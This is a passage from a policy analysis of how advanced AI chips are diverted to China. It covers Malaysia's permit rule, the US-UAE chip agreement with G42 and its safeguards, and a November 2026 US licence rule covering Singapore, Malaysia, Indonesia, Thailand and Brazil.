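In both the Aperia and Megaspeed investigations, servers left Singapore for Malaysia, and Singapore's police wanted to know whether they had stayed there. Malaysia's government is better placed to find out, because its customs officers control the next border and its officials can visit the data centres. In July 2025 it also introduced a permit requirement aimed at advanced AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. Singapore has no such requirement. There is no public record that Malaysia has refused a permit, stopped a shipment or charged anyone under this rule.

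### A stop on the way or the final destination

A server that crosses from Singapore into Malaysia may well have reached a genuine customer. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and much of it has gone to Johor. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that data centres made up 43.9 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.4 per cent in 2021. A declaration that servers are bound for Johor is therefore believable, which also makes it good cover for diversion.

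Chips that stay in Malaysia can still serve customers in China. Industry sources told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves such customers. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 0.7 gigawatts could run about 500,000 of them. The real number is probably much lower, because much of the capacity is used for ordinary computing. But the upper limit is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all the chips diverted to China by the end of 2025.

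Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, brought its own servers into Malaysia and rented space for them. The New York Times reported that it ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). If that is correct, Alibaba could use the chips without anyone moving them out of Malaysia, so a permit for departing goods would not have applied. Malaysian rules also do not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about customers and limits their Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer.

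### What the rule requires

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the permit requirement on 14 July 2025 under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law meant to keep sensitive goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The Act lists strategic items that always need a permit, and AI chips as a class were not on that list. Section 12 is a catch-all clause for unlisted goods.

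MITI took most of its technical definitions from the US rules. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, its main chip category, 3U090, mirrors the US entry 3A090. Other categories cover computers that contain such chips. The directive applies to chips from any country, although MITI's announcement referred to chips of US origin.

Anyone who intends to export the chips, tranship them or bring them into Malaysia in transit must first check whether the product meets the specifications. If it does and a weapons-related use is possible, they must send MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat an assessment form at least 30 days before the shipment. The secretariat then decides whether the shipment needs a permit. A permit application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification.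 Cargo in transit may spend only hours in port, so the trader has to give notice well before the goods arrive.

According to Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a person who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about US$2.4 million), or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. These maximums are half as high for a person or company that acted unintentionally or without knowledge. RM20 million is about the price of 24 servers with eight H100s each, so a company moving hundreds of servers at a time could treat the fine as a business cost. The prison term is the stronger deterrent, provided that the people responsible are in Malaysia.

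### The weapons condition

MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) describes the permit as applying to "all exports, tranships and transits" of these chips. The Act gives the ministry less power, because section 12 requires notice only if a trader knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods will serve a "restricted activity". A restricted activity is supporting the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do so.

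Under MITI's announcement, a trader in Johor would need a permit to send 100 servers to a Chinese internet company that trains chatbots. On the plain reading of the Act given by Rahmat Lim, a Malaysian law firm, the trader would not even have to notify MITI unless the trader had some reason to suspect a weapons use. MITI repeated its broader requirement in November 2026, but a court would have to apply the Act, and a defence lawyer would raise the point. Singapore's catch-all clause has the same limitation, which is one reason its prosecutors rely on fraud charges.

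Malaysia could remove the doubt by adding AI chips to its list of strategic items, because listed goods need a permit whatever their purpose. MITI said in July 2025 that it was reviewing whether to do so and described the permit as a way to close the gap in the meantime. It still cited the July 2025 requirement when it explained the rule again 16 months later, which suggests that it has not listed the chips.

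Malaysia comes close to enforcing American controls by requiring a re-export licence. MITI could reject an application because the United States had not approved the shipment, although it says that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. It is unclear what an applicant should submit when US law requires no licence for the journey.

### How the permit differs from fraud charges

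| | Malaysia's permit rule | Singapore's fraud charges |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Sending chips out of or through the country without the required notice or permit | Lying to a supplier to obtain servers |
| Main evidence | Shipping records and, on the plain reading, a reason to suspect a weapons use | The buyer's statements to the supplier and proof of its intentions |
| Longest prison term | 10 years | 20 years |
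| What it misses | Chips that stay in the country and serve foreign customers remotely | Sales in which nobody deceives the supplier |

The permit rule lets officials act before the chips leave the country, without needing a reluctant American supplier as a witness. It could also catch a trader who has told the supplier the truth, which Singapore's fraud law does not. But the weapons condition may remove much of this advantage, and Malaysia's prosecutors, unlike Singapore's, have not brought charges.

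Malaysian prosecutors may find the Customs Act 1967 easier to use. MITI warned that giving customs officers false information about these goods is a serious offence, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). If a trader declared AI servers as ordinary office computers, prosecutors could show that the declaration was false without proving what the buyer in China wanted the servers for.

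The lack of reported cases is hard to interpret. Diverters may be avoiding Malaysia because of the rule, or they may be sending servers out under false descriptions. MITI may also be refusing permits without announcing it. Customs data would help distinguish these possibilities. If China's recorded server imports from Malaysia fell after July 2025 while those from neighbouring countries rose, that would suggest traders had changed their routes.

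### Malaysia's own inquiry

MITI said in March 2025 that it was looking into the servers from Singapore, according to SAYS's *Nvidia AI Chips Allegedly Shipped To Malaysia After Passing Through Singapore*. Malaysian police opened a case in April, after US allegations that companies had obtained and diverted AI chips through Malaysia. They are investigating under the Strategic Trade Act and looking for local companies that acted as fronts, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). MITI leads the inquiry, which also includes customs, the central bank and the tax authority.

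These agencies can obtain most of the Malaysian evidence, including shipping records and bank transfers. But after 19 months, Saifuddin announced no findings and declined to say whether police had found evidence supporting the allegations, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). So it is still not publicly known whether the servers from Singapore stayed in Malaysia.

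Other ministers sounded more confident that nothing was wrong. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" against it and no formal foreign request. Three days later the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia. But the same day MITI said it was still working with customs to find out whether any had left. It also said that its routine visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant had not cleared the company.

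Anwar also said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that his government had contacted Malaysia about the servers in the fraud case. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it sought information on Megaspeed from "other destination jurisdictions" as well as the United States. These accounts are compatible if Singapore asked Malaysia informally or only about the fraud case. Malaysia did not need a formal request to check its own customs records.

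On 1 December Johari told parliament that his officials did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips, so he had asked the United States for a list, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, so MITI has no applications to consult. Customs officers have import declarations, but these may describe an AI server only as a computer.

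An exit permit is much harder to enforce without a record of what came in. If 1,000 servers enter the country and traders get permits to send 100 out, inspectors should find 900 still there. If nobody recorded the 1,000, inspectors who find 600 can't tell that 300 are missing.

The American list may have gaps too unless server makers contribute their sales records. Malaysia could also collect much of the information itself by requiring the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects to report the serial numbers and owners of the servers they house.

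### The trade agreement with the United States

In October 2025 Malaysia and the United States signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which links US tariff rates to many Malaysian commitments. Article 5.2 goes much further than the permit rule. As quoted by the Malaysian blog charleshector (2025), it requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US". It also requires Malaysia to help restrict its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List and the US Treasury's sanctions list. The US Trade Representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions only cooperation on export controls.

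Malaysia had not ratified the agreement by June 2026. In July Johari said the government would assess it and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). There is no public record of ratification since. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed an agreement subject to ratification should not act to defeat its purpose but does not yet have to carry it out. Even after ratification, Malaysia would have to put the commitments into domestic law before prosecutors could charge anyone with breaking them.

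One domestic objection, set out on charleshector, is that an earlier provision of the agreement ends Malaysia's non-alignment by requiring it to mirror US sanctions regardless of its own interests. On this view, Article 5.2 aligns Malaysia further with the US. Five opposition MPs sued the government over the agreement, and in June 2026 Anwar and the government applied to have the case struck out, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026).

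How far Article 5.2 would bind Malaysia depends largely on what "in force" means. If it covers only the controls in force in October 2025, Malaysia knew what it was accepting. If it also covers every later control, US officials could change Malaysia's obligations without asking its parliament, and Malaysia would even have to align itself with the November 2026 rule that restricts chip sales to Malaysia.

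Ministers have answered mainly by citing trade and the limits on what they will accept. On 1 December Anwar said that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its RM233 billion semiconductor trade with the United States but would not agree to conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. Johari wants the United States to take Malaysia's commitments into account when it sets new tariffs, which he said could reach 28 per cent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). The government is seeking credit for promises it has not ratified. This may be good bargaining, but it leaves open who would decide which controls Malaysia enforces.

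In practice Malaysia has already done some of what Article 5.2 describes. On 24 November 2026, a day after BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia urged data-centre operators to cut links with all seven, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. The News International called this an order. If it was only advice, an operator that ignores it may lose its American suppliers but does not necessarily break Malaysian law.

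### When only one neighbour tightens its rules

A causeway and a bridge connect Singapore with Johor, and many companies have offices on one side and servers on the other. If Malaysia enforces its permit strictly while Singapore leaves most AI servers off its control list, a diverter can ship from Singapore to Hong Kong instead. The diverter would still risk a fraud charge for lying to a supplier in Singapore.

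Servers already in Johor could also leave through Singapore. A trader would tell MITI that the buyer was a Singapore company, and MITI would have to judge whether that company was genuine. Singapore's authorities hold the company's accounts and customs records, so MITI would depend on information from Singapore when deciding on the permit. Once the servers were in Singapore, their owner could send them on without another Malaysian permit.

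The stricter hub also loses legitimate business. Johor's port of Tanjung Pelepas competes with Singapore for transshipment cargo, and a forwarder that cannot wait 30 days will use whichever port does not require notice. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the other to tighten its rules first. Stricter controls on departing goods also give Chinese customers more reason to rent chips that stay in Johor, unless Malaysia or the United States controls remote access too.

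The two governments could reduce these problems without adopting identical laws. They could start by matching Singapore's export declarations for servers with Malaysia's import declarations to check whether each consignment had arrived. Both could then require permits for AI chips going to third countries, but only a report with serial numbers for chips moving between Singapore and Malaysia. Companies could keep moving servers between Singapore and Johor, while anyone diverting chips would face the same check whether they exported from Singapore or Malaysia. Some diverters would probably move to Thailand or Indonesia, where they would need new front companies and a believable reason to order so many servers.

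## Chip supply in exchange for safeguards in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is a re-export hub with a mixed record. Smugglers have moved nuclear equipment and goods bound for Russia through Dubai. From late 2023, sellers needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, whereas most sales to Singapore and Malaysia needed none. US officials could therefore set conditions before any chips were shipped. The Emirati government and its main AI company, G42, accepted those conditions and also offered a great deal of investment. By July 2026 G42 could buy the chips without a licence, but most details of its promises are secret.

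### From Microsoft's investment to licence-free chips

G42 is a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi that used to work closely with Chinese technology firms. In late 2023 it announced that it was cutting those ties, selling its Chinese investments and moving to non-Chinese equipment. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* describes this as a response to US fears that China could gain access to American technology through the company.

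In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud, according to Microsoft (2024). The companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The US and UAE governments were consulted on its terms but are not parties to it. The two governments made their own AI cooperation agreement that September, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*.

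The bargain grew much larger in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus. G42 would build the campus and American companies would run the data centres, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. The Emirates could buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year and had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

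G42 was due to receive about a fifth of the chips, but by July 2025 the Commerce Department did not plan to approve any for it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025). The first licences under the May agreement went only to American companies with data centres in the Emirates. On 19 November 2025 the department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026).

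In July 2026 BIS replaced most of this licensing with a list of approved recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Emirati government agencies also qualify, but state-owned corporations do not. Everyone else in the Emirates still needs a licence.

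The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. In September 2026 G42 was in preliminary talks about bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). American ownership would make it easier for US courts and officials to obtain the company's records.

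### Chips licensed and delivered

| Approval | Recipient | Amount | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | All in the country by November 2025 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s, as GB300s | None by early November 2025; due within months |
| Autumn 2025 | American companies | No number published | No number published |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent | First batch by May 2026; no number published |
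| July 2026 | Everyone on the approved list | No limit | No number published |

Microsoft published its own amounts as equivalents of Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip. Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* adds that the second group of chips was meant for Microsoft's own data centres. A GB300 does 16-bit arithmetic about eight times as fast as an A100, so 60,400 A100s are equivalent to roughly 7,500 GB300s, less than a quarter of the amount approved for G42.

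The Emirati embassy in Washington made the first delivery to the campus public in a statement quoted in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. Analysts at TrendForce estimated that the first 200 megawatts would need about 100,000 chips, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world’s largest set of AI data centres* (2025). G42's 35,000 chips would meet about a third of that need. In late October 2026, the 200 megawatts were not yet operating but were expected to start before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

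Nobody outside the companies and the two governments can say how many chips are in the Emirates. Until July 2026, the licences set an upper limit, which US officials knew even when it wasn't public. The new rule sets no limit for approved buyers, so officials must now rely on export declarations and on reports from suppliers and operators.

### What the Emirates and G42 promised

| Subject | Published | Not published |
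|---|---|---|
| Users | Campus computing power is for large US cloud companies and approved providers, with stricter identity checks on customers | The customers, and how anyone verifies the checks |
| US operators | American companies run the data centres | Their contracts with G42 |
| Physical security | Access controls, staff screening and separation of regulated machines | The detailed standards and any audit results |
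| Reporting | G42 must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | What it reports, how often and to whom |
| Chinese equipment | G42 said it was replacing it | An inventory, or independent confirmation that it is gone |

Most of the physical and technical measures are part of what G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and secure facilities for American chips. G42 says this environment includes continuous monitoring and logging and draws on US government cybersecurity standards. The reporting condition comes from the November 2025 approval, as quoted by Times of AI.

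G42 has also announced plans for a "common operating picture", a system that would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and what they are authorised to do. It would check their locations and use cryptography to track how much computing they do. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. The system was not yet in place in spring 2026. The State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment operational but said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the additional system, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

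Neither the text of the 2024 assurance agreement nor the conditions attached to the licences are public. Microsoft lists the subjects the agreement covers, including physical security, export controls and checks on customers, but not the requirements for each. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed security plan would help a thief. Publishing the number of inspections and the share of chips accounted for would reveal much less, and without those figures outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions are strict.

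The July 2026 rule does publish one important condition, which is that the company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the approved list. The purchaser and any intermediary need not be, so an unlisted trading company can still order servers for an approved recipient. A supplier that checks only whether the named recipient is on the list could be deceived, as Dell allegedly was in Singapore. *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, points out that BIS's other restrictions on end uses and end users still apply to approved companies.

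### Reasons to expect the bargain to hold

The Emirates wants more chips every year, and the United States can stop supplying them. At the reported limit of 500,000 chips a year, a one-year suspension would deprive the country of enough chips to fill all of Stargate UAE. This penalty would be far heavier than the fines in Malaysia's permit rule, and a state planning 5 gigawatts of data centres could not ignore it the way a front company could.

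There is some evidence that the inducement works. G42 gave up its Chinese partners before it was assured of large supplies, and it accepted monitoring that few cloud companies would want. The US government also showed it was willing to wait by approving nothing for G42 in the first six months after the campus announcement. The expiry date in the July rule preserves some of this pressure.

Inspections would also be easier than in Southeast Asia, where chips can pass through many small companies. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, weighs more than a tonne, draws about 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so an operator could not quietly move hundreds of racks to a rented office. Stargate UAE would hold about 7,000 racks in known buildings, and American staff would be there every day. BIS already has an export control officer in the country.

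That advantage may shrink. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that planners have since been designing a network of smaller, protected sites across the country, some of them underground, to replace the single campus. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Inspectors could still manage a dozen large sites, but visits would take longer, and operators might restrict access to buildings that also house military computing.

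### Reasons to doubt it

Chips already delivered to the Emirates will keep working if relations with the United States worsen, so a threat to withhold the next shipment will matter less once the country has a million of them. It will matter less still if China can offer good chips of its own. Withholding chips would also cut off American companies, because OpenAI and Microsoft will depend on the same data centres. Spreading deliveries over many years helps the United States keep its leverage, but the July rule gave up part of that control by letting approved companies order as many chips as Nvidia will sell them.

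Money has also shaped the terms. In autumn 2025 Nvidia's chief executive complained that chip deliveries were waiting for the Emirates to finalise their investments in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. This condition is unrelated to diversion, and if the United States holds back chips to secure investment, it may also release them for investment before the safeguards are finished. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the July rule creates revenue for American technology firms and rewards an ally against Iran.

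The American operators are supposed to be a safeguard, but they have business interests in the UAE. Microsoft is a shareholder in G42. OpenAI signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi in autumn 2026, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). None of this suggests that either company would hide a violation, but a company that hopes for investment from its host is a poor substitute for an independent inspector.

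Remote access is probably the greatest weakness. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics fear the Emirates' computing power could end up rented to China. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have the computing power of about 2 million H100s when complete. A Chinese developer that rented a third of the cluster would have about as much computing power as all the chips diverted to China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate of those chips.

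The published safeguards address this mainly by checking customers' identities. That will catch a Chinese company that uses its own name, but perhaps not one that rents through a new firm in a third country. The business plan makes these checks harder, because the Commerce Department expects the campus to serve customers across a region with nearly half the world's population, and G42 wants AI services to become an Emirati export. Tracking how much computing each customer uses would help investigators find the largest customers, which matter most, but investigators would still have to establish who was behind each account.

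### Pax Silica and access to chips

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a group of friendly states to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Singapore was an early signatory of its declaration, and the Emirates joined in January 2026. The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. It calls on members to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", make their supply chains more secure and invest together. It does not require them to adopt US export controls or admit inspectors, and it does not guarantee them any chips.

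Membership in Pax Silica has had no visible effect on access to chips so far. G42 won its first approval before the grouping existed. BIS cited the Emirates' military cooperation, investments and export controls to justify the July 2026 rule, and did not mention Pax Silica. Singapore's membership did not exempt it from the licence requirement BIS introduced in November 2026.

The grouping may matter more for spreading safeguards. G42 presents its monitoring plan as a blueprint for other members, which could make it easier for American officials to ask for the same monitoring elsewhere. But members that adopt the plan currently have no assurance of better treatment than those that do not.

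### What each state had to offer

*U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Gulf agreements as pairing Gulf money and ambition with American technology. The Emirates also had energy, land and a military partnership that became more valuable to Washington during the conflict with Iran. Just as important, the country could deliver on its promises quickly. Most of the chips not held by American companies were to go to one state-backed company, so officials in Abu Dhabi could end partnerships with Chinese firms and accept monitoring with only a few decisions.

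Singapore has reliable courts and detailed company records, but it has little room for giant data centres. Much of its chip trade also runs through private companies that the government does not control, so the government can promise to investigate them but cannot guarantee that they will all follow the rules. Singapore also had little reason to bargain before the licence rule of November 2026.

Malaysia has land, power and server factories, and in its unratified trade agreement it offered to align with US export controls. In return it sought lower tariffs rather than an assured supply of chips. Conditions like G42's would also be harder on Malaysia than on the UAE. Many of Malaysia's data centres reportedly serve customers in China, and their operators could lose their main business if a rule reserved the best chips for American operators and approved providers.

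## The US licence rule of November 2026 for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also requires licences for data centres anywhere that give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. BIS released it while the press was covering the Megaspeed investigations, but US officials had been working on licensing chip sales to Southeast Asia for almost two years. The Emirates had negotiated its own terms before most of its chips arrived, whereas these five countries had to respond to a rule that took effect within days of its release.

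### Two earlier attempts

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It sorted countries into three groups, which APLN's *AI Competition in Southeast Asia* describes as traditional allies and trusted partners, a middle group of more than 100 countries, and countries of concern or under US arms embargoes. Singapore and most of Southeast Asia were in the middle group.

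The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave each country in the middle group an allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre companies that BIS had approved had separate limits. A buyer could get about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. *What Will Trump 2.0 Do?*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, called the framework an expansive and interventionist strategy that made Washington the gatekeeper for AI.

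The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, just before that period ended, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and several US allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied.

By July 2025 the Commerce Department had drafted a narrower rule for Malaysia and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Nation Thailand's *US plans to restrict AI chip exports to Thailand and Malaysia* (2025). Under the draft, companies headquartered in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping chips there without a licence for a few months. w.media's *Malaysia, Thailand targeted for AI chip curbs over China concerns* adds that officials planned exemptions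 to protect chip packaging, in which factories enclose finished chips for use in devices, because many companies do this work in Southeast Asia.

Officials had planned to issue that draft together with the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal came in November 2026, and by then the list of countries had grown from two to five and included Singapore.

### Licences for the five countries

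The new requirement covers exports and re-exports to the five countries and transfers within them. A Singapore company that sells a server to another Singapore company may therefore need a US licence even if the server stays in the same building. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This should let officials respond faster if people diverting chips move to a neighbouring state.

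Sellers do not need this licence for chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American ultimate parent, provided the sellers report the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without waiting for approval, while a Malaysian-owned competitor there has to apply for a licence.

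The requirement depends on where the chips go, so it does not affect most of what Nvidia used to bill to Singapore. Singapore's fraud law does not apply to a trader who truthfully tells Dell that it will resell servers to a Malaysian company, but the US rule now requires Dell to apply for a licence before making that sale.

BIS also learns from licence applications about sales it could otherwise miss, such as servers shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. An application names the buyer and the intended site, and BIS can ask for a visit before it decides. But BIS still relies largely on what the buyer says, and a diverter who lies on a supplier's end-user form could tell the same lie in a licence application.

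The exclusion for American companies gives diverters a reason to set up front companies in the United States. A US front would be riskier to run than one in Singapore, because US prosecutors could obtain its records and arrest its managers without another government's help.

### Licences for data centres with Chinese customers

The second requirement applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS decides these applications case by case.

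The licence covers the hardware and what its owner will use it for. BIS has not declared that renting out a server is an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the agency's old position on cloud computing. If a data centre buys chips for Malaysian customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the owner bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

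Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies are a harder case, because their chips arrived before the rule existed. BIS requires them to obtain a licence within 90 days if they want to continue, or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on an operator that plans to buy more chips, but less well on one that already has all it needs.

Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers "contestable". If those arrangements were already unlawful, operators could face penalties for business they believed US law allowed. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 would help their defence.

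| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Both licence requirements take effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments are due |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days for existing data centres end |

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media company shows its users. BIS exempted them because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese internet companies run very large recommender systems, often on the same chips that train language models. An inspector who counts servers cannot tell which of these uses the chips are serving, so unless the operator monitors how the chips are used, the exemption depends on the customer's description of its work.

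### What the threshold means in chips

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. How many chips that is depends on each chip's TPP, for which BIS counts the chip's ordinary speed. Nvidia often advertises a speed twice as high, which its chips reach only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros. The B200, from the generation after the H100, has an ordinary speed of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000.

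| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Chips to reach 12 million | Servers with eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | about 5,000 | about 2,400 | about 300 |
| H100 (2022) | about 15,800 | about 760 | 95 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | about 330 | 42 |

A cluster of 760 H100s needs about 1 megawatt of power, which is small for a data centre, but it can still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base for its January 2025 release, with about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. At that rate, 760 H100s would take about five months. Under the threshold, Chinese companies can therefore train a model like V3 abroad without a licence, though slowly. The threshold does keep them from renting the clusters of tens of thousands of chips that a leading developer would want. As training methods improve, a cluster just below the threshold will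 be able to do more.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if their operators have networked them to work as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. Suppose an operator gives Chinese customers 500 H100s in Johor (7.9 million TPP) and 400 in Singapore (6.3 million TPP). The operator doesn't need a licence for either site by itself, but if the two are linked, it needs one for the combined 14.2 million TPP.

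Operators thus have a reason to keep sites separate. Twenty separate data centres could offer 750 H100s each, 15,000 in total, and each would remain below the limit. A customer would find it hard to train one large model across them without creating the kind of link that BIS counts. But a company that only wants to run a finished model for its users can put a copy in each data centre, because the copies need not work together.

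It is less clear how to count several customers at one site. The Wiley note describes the limit as applying to computing power for "an entity", whereas Morrison Foerster's refers to "companies". An operator with three unrelated Chinese customers, each using 300 H100s, would be below the limit on the first reading and above it on the second. A cautious operator would count the customers' combined use, and one that disagrees with that reading can say so in a comment before the deadline.

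### Why these five countries

BIS's stated reason is that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The case for including the four Southeast Asian countries is easy to see. Investigators have traced servers from Singapore to Malaysia, and BIS has put companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List over Megaspeed. In Indonesia, officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. According to a Straits Times report cited by Ang, they found server racks with the AI chips missing, which suggests that the chips were never installed there.

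Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, since neither the Megaspeed nor the Super Micro case is known to involve it. Taiwan is not on the list, although prosecutors there have brought their own case over AI servers sent to mainland China. A licence requirement for Taiwan would disrupt the factories that make nearly all the chips, so the risk of diversion cannot have been the only consideration. BIS had also removed most licence requirements for the Emirates, another re-export hub, four months earlier.

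Supporters of the rule focus more on the route to China than on the individual countries. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, said the rule closed "dangerous export control loopholes" that China had exploited for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Country-wide licensing has a practical advantage over listing suspects, because a diverter can replace a listed company with a new one in days, but the new company will also need a licence.

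The published reasoning would be more convincing with figures for each country, such as how many end-use checks failed or how many servers inspectors could not find. These would show whether Brazil belongs on the list and give each government specific numbers to improve.

### Delays and costs for honest companies

Even 2,000 extra applications for the five countries would add less than 5 per cent to the number BIS handled in 2024. But a chip application can take much longer to assess than a routine one, because officials must find out who owns the buyer and perhaps who its customers are. Applications from data centres with Chinese customers will also arrive together, ahead of the February deadline.

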